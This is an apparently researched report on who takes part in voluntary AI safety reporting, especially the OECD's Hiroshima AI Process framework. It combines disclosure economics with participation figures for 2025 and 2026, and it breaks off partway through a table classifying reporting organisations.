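# Who takes part in voluntary AI safety reporting, and why

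## What voluntary AI safety reporting is and what taking part means

In voluntary AI safety reporting, an organisation publishes an account of how it finds and manages the risks of its AI systems, though no law requires it to. Some companies do this in a format of their own. In a voluntary reporting scheme, an outside body (a government, an international organisation or a research group) writes questions and invites organisations to answer them. The largest international scheme is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, runs it for the G7 group of large economies. Participants include OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

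A report differs from a pledge, which is a promise about future conduct. A company can sign a pledge without ever reporting what it did next. A report also differs from a disclosure required by law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, places voluntary guidelines, international agreements and industry standards under soft law, and statutes and executive orders under hard law. Reporting schemes belong with soft law, and an organisation can ignore one without breaking any rule. Finally, a report differs from a certificate, which an assessor issues after comparing a company's practices with a standard. Certification is a form of verification, which means a check by someone other than the reporting organisation that what it reports is true. A reporting scheme can run without verification.

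Because reporting is voluntary, some eligible organisations stay out, and it is hard to tell why. Economists use a result called unravelling as a benchmark: if honest disclosure takes no effort and carries no risk, and readers notice silence, all but the worst will disclose. But real reports take staff time and may expose commercial secrets, so an organisation may stay silent even if it has nothing bad to hide. Among organisations that do join, the worry is free riding, where one benefits from the scheme's reputation without doing what earns it.

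### The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, under Japan's presidency, as generative AI models were spreading rapidly. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two texts that followed. The International Guiding Principles address everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The International Code of Conduct gives developers more detailed guidance through 11 actions, including identifying and mitigating risks, reporting publicly and authenticating content. G7 leaders agreed on the package on 30 October 2023, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Bogen and colleagues say digital ministers adopted it in December.

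The Code included no way for outsiders to see who followed it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7, by then under Italy's presidency, committed to monitoring adherence and asked the OECD to work out how.

The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries between July and September 2024. They included AI developers, global technology companies, start-ups, research institutes, academic bodies and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) reports that 14 of the 20 wanted fewer repetitive questions, 12 wanted clearer instructions, and nine wanted explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems" and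 "unreasonable risks". Six asked how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of those six worried about disclosing confidential or commercially sensitive information. Participants also raised the idea of different disclosure levels, such as publishing only aggregate results. The pilot answers stayed confidential, but in the working version the OECD publishes every report in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential material.

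Version 1 opened on 7 February 2025, around the AI Action Summit in Paris. In its launch statement the OECD (2025) named 13 companies that had already promised to report. It invited first reports by 15 April and accepted later ones on a rolling basis. The questionnaire had 39 questions, between two and eight in each of seven sections. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, set out what the sections cover:

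- Risk identification and evaluation: how the organisation classifies risks, looks for them and tests its systems.
- Risk management and information security: data quality, privacy, intellectual property and security measures specific to AI.
- Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems: the reports and technical documentation that the organisation produces.
- Organisational governance, incident management and transparency: governance arrangements, staff training and the response to AI incidents.
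- Content authentication and provenance: how users learn that they are dealing with an AI system, and whether labels or watermarks identify AI-generated content.
- Research and investment in AI safety and societal risks: projects, collaborations and spending, including work on environmental risks.
- Human and global interests: support for digital literacy and for socially useful applications.

A common set of questions is supposed to let readers compare organisations' reports point by point, but the reports under version 1 are less comparable than the format suggests. The OECD set no page limit and asked open-ended questions, and each organisation decided whether to describe a particular model, the whole company or some mixture. The first 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, according to Bogen and colleagues.

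An organisation of any size or technical capability may report if its home jurisdiction belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative on AI policy), or adheres to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which contains the OECD's AI principles. The framework concerns "advanced AI systems", but the definition that Bogen and colleagues report covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, arguably including ordinary spam filters.

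Each organisation attests that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the OECD rules, the secretariat then checks that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links and supporting materials are accessible. The secretariat does not assess the substance, and the OECD warns on the page that lists the reports that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" their content before publication. It may request supporting information, which it will not publish, but the rules do not require it to ask. A company could therefore describe a testing programme that it does not run and still pass all the routine checks.

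An organisation that commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire receives a public listing under the HAIP Brand, with its name, logo and report. The OECD states that the listing does not endorse the organisation's practices or systems, or certify that it complies with the Code. The OECD may delist an organisation that turns out to come from an ineligible jurisdiction, goes more than a year without reporting again, does not respond in time to a request for a further submission, provides information it did not believe to be true, or acts inconsistently with its own report. Because the secretariat does not examine the substance of reports, someone outside would probably have to discover that a company had contradicted its report before the OECD could delist it for doing so.

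### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Version 2.0 distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role (OECD, 2026). A deployer is an organisation that uses or offers AI systems built on models it did not train. Version 1 suited deployers poorly because it included questions about model training that many of them had no reason to answer. Companies also told the OECD that they were unsure whether to write as developers or as deployers. The reports reflect this uncertainty. Bogen and colleagues counted eight written from a developer's perspective, six from a deployer's, and ten that mixed the two or took another approach. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* says that first-round participants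 had asked for separate tracks by role and for structured answer options.

They appear to have received both. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade press, reports that the new version has more closed questions. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, guidance posted with the pilot, describes yes/no questions with optional text fields alongside open-ended ones. It estimates that the form takes three to four hours, depending on how readily available the information is and how much internal coordination the answers need.

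Time matters most to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which the OECD defines as having fewer than 250 employees and which often lack a compliance team. The OECD (2026) said that a main purpose of the revision was to make it easier for SMEs to take part, along with reaching beyond large model developers. The questions now take account of agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Organisations can also refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch.

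Closed answers are quicker to give and easier to compare, but they carry less information. A tick against "tests models before release" does not show how rigorously the company tests or what it does with a bad result, so how much readers learn depends largely on whether organisations use the optional text fields. The revision also did not add verification. The rules the OECD displayed during the pilot contain the same three checks as before and the same statement that the secretariat will not assess substance.

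### Other schemes

Governments had collected promises from AI companies before HAIP reporting began. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven American AI companies, and more firms signed later. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) and to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do. They had no common questionnaire to fill in, so each company decided how to show what it had done.

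The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They are aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess severe risks, at what thresholds they would consider a risk intolerable and how they would respond. Each company chooses its own format. In the HAIP pilot, six organisations asked the OECD for better alignment with other voluntary mechanisms, such as the Seoul and White House commitments, to make reporting easier.

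The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to binding law. It contains measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies choose whether to sign it. According to Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches*, the code is meant to help providers comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign the code.

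Independent groups publish indices that rate AI developers. Academic researchers led from Stanford University compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which experts grade companies' safety practices. Both have asked companies for information that was not already public. The researchers can still score a company that declines to answer, using what it has published elsewhere, so abstaining has a different effect than it does under HAIP.

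### Five levels of participation

An organisation can "take part" in a reporting scheme in at least five ways, and public announcements do not always keep them apart.

An organisation can take part by helping to design the scheme. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists the members of the task force that informed version 1 of the reporting framework, including Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenText, a German AI research centre and SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management. Members had a say in the questions but no duty to answer them. Still, organisations that help with the design often report too. The OECD's call for first reports, *Complete the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework by 15 April 2025* (2025), names eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, that had both contributed to the framework and committed to the first cycle.

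An organisation can take part by pledging, which means publicly promising to report. It counts as a pledger whether or not it has reported. Amazon was one of the 13 pledgers at the launch in February 2025, but its report appeared on 31 October, more than six months after the date for first reports.

An organisation can take part by submitting a report. It counts as a submitter once its report has been published under the scheme, and outsiders have no text to examine until then.

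Organisations that take part don't always answer fully, even though the OECD requires an answer to every question. Bogen and colleagues found that in the first round, several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable", and about a third of the submissions referred to their own earlier answers where a standalone answer was due. Some of these gaps are legitimate. A company that trains no models has little to report about training them, so readers need to know a company's business before treating a gap as evasion.

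Finally, an organisation can update its report. Under the OECD's rules, organisations must complete the framework at least every 12 months and may lose their listing if they do not. But in its launch statements for both versions of the framework, the OECD only invited or welcomed annual updates. An organisation that did not update its report could cite this softer wording.

These levels also matter when studying whether schemes change behaviour. If submitters manage risks better than abstainers, they may have done so before they joined (a selection effect), or joining may have changed their conduct (a treatment effect). To separate the two, a researcher needs to know when each organisation joined and at which level.

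These dates can be far apart. OpenText, a Canadian company that sells information-management software, sat on the task force for version 1 but was not among the 13 pledgers of February 2025, nor among the 19 organisations whose reports the OECD published that April in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The OECD's list contains no OpenText report for 2025. On 29 May 2026, OpenText (2026) announced that it had "today joined" the framework, "among first Canadian companies" to do so. The OECD listed it that day among the organisations that had pledged to complete a report under version 2.0. Another Canadian company, TELUS, had reported more than a year earlier.

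OpenText's own report became public on 2 October 2026, but the company may have filed it some months before. The OECD assigns the report to the second quarter and gives the same publication date to every report from the second and third quarters of that year. OpenText therefore became a participant during the drafting of version 1, in May 2026 or in October 2026, depending on what "participant" means. Its announcement doesn't mention the task force or the missing first year, so it doesn't explain why a company that had advised on the questions did not answer them when they first came out. Salesforce, by contrast, pledged in February 2025, reported that April, contributed to version 2.0 and reported again in 2026.

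## What theory predicts about who discloses and who stays silent

OpenText published no report in the first year of the HAIP framework and gave no reason. A reader could take that as a sign of weak safety practices or an overstretched compliance team, or could conclude little from it. Economists have studied how to interpret this kind of silence since around 1980, mostly by looking at sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. The same reasoning applies to a customer, regulator or journalist who wants to know how carefully an AI company works, but it depends on assumptions that only partly hold for voluntary AI reporting.

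### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and buyers know that he knows. He may reveal as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with even one apple would have said so to raise the price. Likewise, they can take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says. The seller expects this, so he states the true number.

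Grossman assumed a single seller whom buyers had never dealt with and would never meet again, because those conditions make hiding information most tempting. His result still holds, so buyers can interpret silence without any experience of the seller, just by considering who would gain from it. If the argument carried over fully to AI safety reporting, it would apply from the first year of a new scheme.

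Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can reveal or conceal each one, but can't misreport any. The buyer then decides how much to buy. In every outcome where the buyer acts in his own interest whatever the salesman reports, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase, because the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and treats anything missing as unfavourable.

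The argument needs several things to be true at once:

- Disclosure is free.
- The company knows how good its practices are, and readers know that it knows.
- Readers notice silence and draw the unfavourable conclusion.
- Companies can't get away with lying, because readers can check claims cheaply.
- Readers agree on what counts as better.

Readers of AI safety reports are less likely to agree on what counts as good news than buyers of apples, who all prefer more apples. A company that reports finding dangerous capabilities in its own model has shown that it tests seriously, but some readers will conclude only that the model is dangerous. A company with good practices may keep quiet if it can't tell which reaction it will get.

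### When disclosure has a cost

A numerical example shows how much the other premises matter. Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company knows its own score but readers do not. Readers value each reporting company at its true score and each silent company at the average score of all silent companies.

If reporting is free, theory predicts that almost every company will report. Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders assume that a silent company has the average score of all silent companies. When every company is silent, that average is 50, so companies above 50 gain by reporting. The average for the remaining silent companies is then 25, so those above 25 report too, and the average drops to 12.5. This continues until only a company at zero has nothing to gain by reporting.

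Now suppose a company loses 10 points by reporting. When silence is worth 50, only companies above 60 gain by reporting. Once they report, the silent companies average 30, so those above 40 report too. The threshold then drops to 30, then 25, and eventually settles at 20. A company that scores exactly 20 gets 20 − 10 = 10 if it reports. It also gets 10 if it stays silent, because scores between 0 and 20 average 10. More generally, if t is the threshold and c is the number of points lost by reporting, then t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. In this example, a fifth of companies stay silent, and readers can't tell which of them score 1 and which score 19.

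*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces models of this kind to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Researchers usually take the cost to be either the expense of making a claim credible or the harm that follows when regulators, customers or competitors act on it. AI adds some costs of its own. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed the risk that very detailed disclosures would help people misuse AI. They also thought that companies without legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress what they know about risks. They suggested safe harbours, which would shield a company from some legal consequences of what it reveals, and tiered disclosure, which would give the most sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. Both proposals would lower c in the example.

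Disclosure is also a greater burden for small companies, because filling in a questionnaire takes roughly the same staff time at a company of any size. Suppose that small companies face a cost of 30 and that readers compare them only with each other. Their threshold is then 60, and the silent ones have an average score of 30, compared with 10 for silent large companies. Silence from a small company is therefore much weaker evidence of bad practice, and a reader who interprets silence the same way for both groups will underrate small companies.

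If readers can't tell which companies face which cost, each group's choices affect the other's. With equal numbers of large and small companies, readers assume a silent company would score about 22 points, so large companies report if they score above 32 and small ones if they score above 52. More large companies stay silent than when readers judge the two groups separately, because small companies with decent scores also stay silent and raise the score readers assume for all silent companies.

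Bertomeu and colleagues generalize the model so that each company privately knows its own cost of reporting. A company reports if its value minus that cost is at least what readers think a silent company is worth. Some companies with poor results but low costs will therefore report, and some with good results but high costs will not. They tested the model on managers' earnings forecasts, which contained many negative surprises that models with a single known cost would rule out.

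Bertomeu and colleagues also show that every company may disclose even when disclosure has a cost, contrary to a common belief. If very bad outcomes are common enough, readers may think so poorly of silent companies that even mediocre companies accept the cost of disclosing to set themselves apart. The example excludes this possibility because its scores are evenly spread. The possibility could matter for frontier developers if readers suspect that some silent company is running a catastrophic risk.

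### When a company may have nothing to report

Companies protect commercial secrets because disclosing them has a cost. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information that would move the share price but leave the firm's future earnings unchanged. He argued that investors don't know whether a silent manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this explanation further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

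Suppose reporting is free again, but one company in five has never measured its safety and so has no score to report. These companies would average 50 if measured, like the population as a whole, and readers can't tell them from companies hiding a low score. Companies that know their scores then stay silent if they score below about 31. If half of all companies have never measured, that threshold rises to about 41. In general, if a share q of companies has never measured, the threshold t solves q(50 − t) = (1 − q)t²/200. Adding a reporting cost of 10 to the one-in-five case raises the threshold from about 31 to about 42.

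Milgrom recognised that his proof assumes the buyer can check both the data and the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Readers of AI safety reports can't check whether a company has reported everything it knows, because a company that ran an alarming test and omitted it looks the same from outside as one that never ran the test.

Ignorance is a better excuse for some companies than for others. In Dye's model, a firm is no worse because its manager has no forecast. But never testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities is itself a poor safety practice, so readers should think less of a developer that hasn't done it. A deployer that bought its model from another company may have no way of knowing how the developer filtered the training data. Version 2.0 of the HAIP framework separates companies by role, which should make it harder to feign ignorance, because a company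 that sees only questions suited to its role has less excuse for not knowing the answers.

### When readers overlook silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory. In their game, a sender with private information chose whether to show it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, so unravelling remained incomplete. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld, at least when they had no repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

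Suppose that half the audience in the example assumes a silent company is average, at 50, while the other half works out the true average of the silent companies. With a reporting cost of 10, the threshold satisfies t − 10 = t/4 + 25, which gives about 47. Nearly half of all companies now stay silent, compared with a fifth when the whole audience works out the true average. The audience values the silent companies at about 37 on average, although their true average is about 23. Even if reporting were free, a third of companies would stay silent, so only shortening the form would leave much of this silence in place.

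Real readers probably interpret silence less well than the receivers in the experiment, who knew that a sender had information to give. Someone who buys an AI service may not know that a reporting scheme exists. Readers also get little feedback, because serious AI incidents are rare and often hard to trace to practices that a company failed to disclose. According to an article on VoxEU, an economics site, policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". An organiser could help by listing eligible companies that have not reported beside those that have. Independent indices partly do this when they score a company that declines to answer.

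Business customers have more reason to take notice than the general public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to firms further down the supply chain. These firms bear safety-related costs, so they will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a commercial reason to invest in safety. Competition among the customer firms generally increases this investment. The paper analyses spending on safety, not reporting. But a provider can charge extra for safety only if customers can recognise it, so these customers should also want reports and ask suppliers that have not written one why not.

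### When nobody can check the claims

Grossman distinguished claims that buyers can verify from claims they can't. A buyer can check that a box holds ten oranges by counting them, but patients can't easily test a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, partly because "best" is vague.

If companies in the example can write whatever they like, a company at 10 can describe its practices in the same words as a company at 90. Every company would make high claims if readers believed them, so sensible readers give the claims no weight. They value every reporting company at 50, and the reports don't show which companies are safer.

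Participation may still be high. With a reporting cost of 10, every company will report if readers value silent companies below 40. The theory equally allows every company to stay out if readers think silent companies are average. In either case, readers couldn't infer anything about quality from the number of members. Milgrom mentioned a related outcome in which the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman makes only uninformative ones. He dismissed it as unnatural because his buyer could rely on precise and truthful data. That outcome is more reasonable to expect where readers can't verify anything.

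HAIP reports fall in between, because readers can check some of the claims for themselves. A company that names its outside evaluator and links to the results risks more if the claim is false than one that says only that it tests its models. Specific statements are therefore better evidence than general ones, even when both appear in the same unverified report.

A report can also be entirely true and still be flattering. In another version of Milgrom's game, the buyer has time to absorb only a few of the salesman's facts, and the salesman picks the most favourable. A sceptical buyer then assumes that the missing facts are no better than the weakest one he has seen. Open-ended questions and 60-page reports give companies plenty of room to select facts this way, while set questions give them less because they must also answer on their weak points.

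Grossman proposes warranties for claims that buyers can't check. Buyers can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so the manufacturer can promise to pay if it does. In his model, rational buyers refuse an offer with less than a full warranty because they infer that the seller would profit at their expense. An AI company could similarly accept liability for certain incidents, but only where people can observe the harm, trace it to the company and expect the company to be able to pay. A false HAIP report can lead to delisting, a much smaller penalty than such liability.

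### Three other reasons to take part

In the theory discussed so far, companies report to show readers what their practices are. They may also join a reporting program because of what joining signals, because members share a reputation, or because they hope to avoid regulation. These motives are theoretical, and companies' own explanations may differ.

Costly signalling goes back to Spence (1973), who, in Milgrom's summary, treated higher education as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent. Such a signal works when it costs good candidates less than bad ones. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 40 points to an AI company. An outside audit costs a careful company 15, because its records are in order, and a careless company 60. Only the careful company will buy the audit, so a reader can infer from the purchase that the company is careful. Both companies would complete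 a questionnaire that cost each of them 10, so a reader could not use it to tell them apart.

This creates a difficulty for organisers who want a shorter form. If readers can check the answers, a shorter form brings in more companies and readers learn more. If they can't, the effort a company put into reporting may have been the main sign of how much it cared, and a short form takes very little effort. Bertomeu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which companies that can't afford verification reveal their value by publicly spending an amount equal to it. This works in theory because it leaves all of those companies with nothing, which also makes it an unattractive model for a reporting scheme.

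Potoski and Prakash treat ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management, as a club whose members share a reputation. Members take environmental measures beyond those they would have chosen on their own, and in return they can use the standard's good name. Only members can use the name, and one member's use doesn't reduce its value to the others. The HAIP Brand has the same structure, so a company may want its logo on the OECD's list even if it expects few people to open its report.

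A club's reputation helps careful companies only if the public can tell members from outsiders and doesn't blame all AI companies equally after an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a free-rider problem among frontier AI developers, in which one company's carelessness could devastate the entire industry. A developer that cuts corners keeps the savings while its competitors bear most of the damage.

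Companies may also take part to forestall regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) note that consumers who want a law must spend time and money campaigning for it. Suppose a law would be worth 40 to consumers but campaigning for it would cost them 15, leaving a net gain of 25. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 25, consumers gain nothing by campaigning, and companies avoid the stricter law. A working-paper version gives conditions under which this arrangement makes some people better off and nobody worse off, after counting the costs of influencing policy. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that American companies released fewer toxic chemicals where the threat of regulation was greater.

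Their theory concerns companies that restrain themselves, and a company can file a report without doing so. A company that spends an afternoon filling out a questionnaire has not given the public benefits worth 25, unless writing the report leads it to change something. Reporting alone could prevent a law only if legislators accepted it as a substitute.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is less hopeful about voluntary programmes in which the government gives companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier work had treated these programmes as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. In Lyon's model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has blocked something stronger. Companies would then have little regulation to forestall, and they could join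 simply for the publicity.

### Strict and lax entry terms

In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash studied voluntary programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency and described a tension between attracting members and upholding standards. The good a programme does depends on both how many companies join and what it requires of them.

Suppose a club's label is worth 40 to each member as long as members keep their promises, and the cost of keeping them is spread evenly across companies, from 0 to 80. If nobody checks, every company can join and claim the label for free. Almost none has a reason to keep its promises, and the label loses its value once readers realise this. If the club introduces checks that catch every cheat and cost each member 10, companies join only if their promises cost less than 30 to keep, which is three in eight. If the checks cost 30, only one in eight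 joins. The organiser gains honest members but loses some companies that would have improved their practices under lighter terms.

*Regulation by Reputation*, a study of 224 clubs that non-profit organisations join to show they are well run, also treats monitoring and sanctions as additions to the cost of membership. The study found strict versions of both more often in clubs that focus on fundraising and in clubs that offer certification. Donors may give more to members of such clubs if the label is credible, which would help to pay for the checks.

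A club's members and the public may also disagree about how large the club should be. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) models the tension between free riding and congestion, the loss that existing members suffer when others join. For a reputation club, congestion could mean that a label stands out less as more companies hold it. Existing members might then prefer a small club, while the public would benefit from every additional company that improves. An organiser that answers to members could therefore choose different terms from one that answers to the public.

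Generous rewards don't necessarily attract more members. Coglianese and Nash found that the government programmes with the most significant regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, and they looked to programme design for an explanation. Agencies may have demanded more from companies before relaxing the rules for them, which would explain the pattern. The HAIP framework, by contrast, has light entry terms and a modest reward. On this theory, attracting members should be easier for HAIP than showing that membership means something.

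### Testable predictions

The theories lead to several predictions that the record of AI safety reporting can support or contradict:

- Large companies should report more often than small ones, because they can spread the fixed cost. The gap should narrow when the form gets shorter. If readers can verify reports, the small companies that do report should also have better practices on average than the large ones, since only strong small companies find it worthwhile.
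- Companies that expect regulation should join more readily than companies that don't. If they are trying to forestall a law, they should join as a bill gains support and lose interest if it fails. Steady participation after the threat has passed would point to another motive.
- Companies that sell AI to other businesses should report more often than companies that sell mainly to consumers, especially where customers bear the cost of safety failures and ask about them before buying.
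- Verification should reduce membership at first and make each remaining report more informative. Without it, companies with good and bad practices should make similar general claims, and membership should be a poor guide to which companies are safer.

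## Who has pledged, reported and returned

By 30 November 2026, 44 organisations had published 60 reports under the HAIP framework: 25 in the first round in 2025 and 35 under version 2.0. Sixteen organisations had reported in both rounds. These totals come from the OECD's list of reports, which gives each organisation's name, country, reporting period and publication date. The OECD does not publish a retention rate or the number of pledgers that went on to report. The figures for both below are this report's own, based on matching names across the OECD's lists.

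The matching took some judgement. TELUS and its subsidiary TELUS Digital count as two organisations because they filed separate reports in 2025. "One Malt", on the 2026 pledge list, is almost certainly the French freelancing platform Malt. Google's 2026 pledge and report are inferred from an entry on each list that has no legible name and appears where Google would fit. Google's 2025 report, which other sources confirm, is also listed without a legible name.

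### The first round

MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, published the first report on 15 February 2025, eight days after the framework opened. There were 19 reports by the start of May and 24 by late November. Infosys, an Indian IT services company, brought the total to 25 on 29 December.

Nine of the first 24 submitters were from Japan and seven were from the United States, according to Bogen and colleagues. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Eighteen of the 24 were large enterprises (at least 250 employees), three were medium-sized (50 to 249) and three were micro enterprises (fewer than ten). None had 10 to 49 employees.

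Large organisations made up three-quarters of submitters, although they are a small minority of all companies. This fits the prediction that a fixed reporting cost keeps small companies out, but it is weak evidence because small companies are also less likely to develop advanced AI. Nobody has counted the eligible organisations of each size, so the participation rate for each size is unknown.

All 13 companies that the OECD named as pledgers in February 2025 were large, and all of them reported in the first round that year. Seven reports appeared by the 15 April target date, five more by 23 April, and Amazon's at the end of October. The other 12 submitters were not on the February list. They included all six small and medium-sized organisations that took part.

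### The second round

No new reports appeared for nine months after the Infosys report. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) still counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026. The OECD was replacing the questionnaire during this period and had opened a pilot of the new version by March. It published 31 reports together on 2 October. Organisations had submitted them between June and September, according to the OECD's November 2026 blog post *Inside AI risk management*. Four more reports followed in November.

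| Country | First round | Second round | Returning in second round | New in second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| United States | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
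| Israel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** | **16** | **19** |

France accounts for all of the growth. The first round had 25 reports and the second had 35, ten of them from France. Nine newcomers from other countries offset the nine first-round submitters that had not returned. The one submitter from Luxembourg is Criteo, an advertising-technology company founded in Paris, so the French influence may be slightly larger than the table shows. Italy and the United Kingdom are the only G7 countries with no report in either round.

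The OECD's list doesn't give organisations' sizes, so it can't show whether the shorter form narrowed the gap between large and small ones. The newcomers include some very large organisations, such as RATP and the software company OpenText, and some firms with almost no public profile.

### Who came back

Nine of the 25 first-round submitters had not reported again by 30 November 2026:

- Amazon
- SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms company
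- Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer
- ABEJA, a smaller Japanese AI company
- AI21, an Israeli developer of language models
- KYP.ai, a German software company
- Milestone, a Danish maker of video software
- TELUS Digital
- West Lake, an American research and education service

The nine organisations without a new report may still submit one, because the OECD accepts reports on a rolling basis. Five of them (Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, ABEJA and KYP.ai) were on its May 2026 list of organisations that had promised to use the new version. TELUS Digital may have thought a separate report unnecessary because its parent company reported again. The OECD has also moved its target dates. In May it encouraged organisations to report by 1 September 2026 for its next analytical review, but in November it gave 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for a forthcoming analytical report.

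All nine organisations that had not returned were past the 12 months that the OECD's rules allow between reports. Of the 16 that did return, only Hitachi and Infosys, which both joined late in 2025, published a second report within a year of their first. The other 14 took well over a year. The OECD caused some of that delay, since a company whose report was due in April 2026 had good reason to wait for a shorter form that was about to appear. The OECD kept all 25 first-round reports on its list, so meeting the annual deadline has not so far been a condition of staying in the scheme.

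Size made little visible difference to who returned. Among the 24 organisations whose size Bogen and colleagues recorded, 12 of the 18 large ones returned, as did three of the six smaller ones. If a fourth smaller organisation had returned, the two rates would have been equal. Infosys, a large organisation that joined too late for their table, also returned.

### From pledge to report

On 29 May 2026 the OECD published the names of 56 organisations that had pledged to report under version 2.0. Six months later, 21 of them had reported. Within a similar period after the February 2025 pledges, 12 of 13 companies reported.

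| Pledgers | Number | Reported by 30 November 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| May 2026, had reported in the first round | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| May 2026, had never reported | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| May 2026, all | 56 | 21 | 38% |

The drop from pledges to reports comes mainly from newcomers. Organisations that had reported before knew what the work involved and often had an earlier report to revise, while newcomers could pledge before working out who would write theirs.

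A lack of staff can't explain all the missing reports. The 35 pledgers that had not reported include Capgemini and Sopra Steria, two of the largest IT services companies in France, as well as the German online retailer Zalando and the CEA, a French public research organisation. Some may have submitted reports that the OECD had not yet published. But none of the four reports that appeared in November came from a pledger, so there is no sign yet that many pledgers are reporting late.

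Fourteen organisations, including Anthropic, Hitachi and the Japanese telecoms group NTT, reported under version 2.0 without having been on the pledge list. Among first-round submitters, pledging only modestly predicted who would return. Of the 16 on the May 2026 pledge list, 11 reported again, as did five of the nine that were not on it.

According to the OECD's press release for version 2.0, more than 50 companies had already pledged to complete the framework. By the end of November, far fewer reports from those companies had appeared. In the first round, the number of reports by late April almost exactly matched the number of pledges.

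### What kinds of organisation report

When the OECD published the first 19 reports, it described the participants as major AI developers, established technology companies, emerging AI developers, and independent experts and academic institutions. It did not say which organisation belonged in which group, so the classification below is a judgement based on each organisation's main business. Eight small firms are unclassified because it is too hard to tell what they do from their names and countries.

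| Kind | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 3: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
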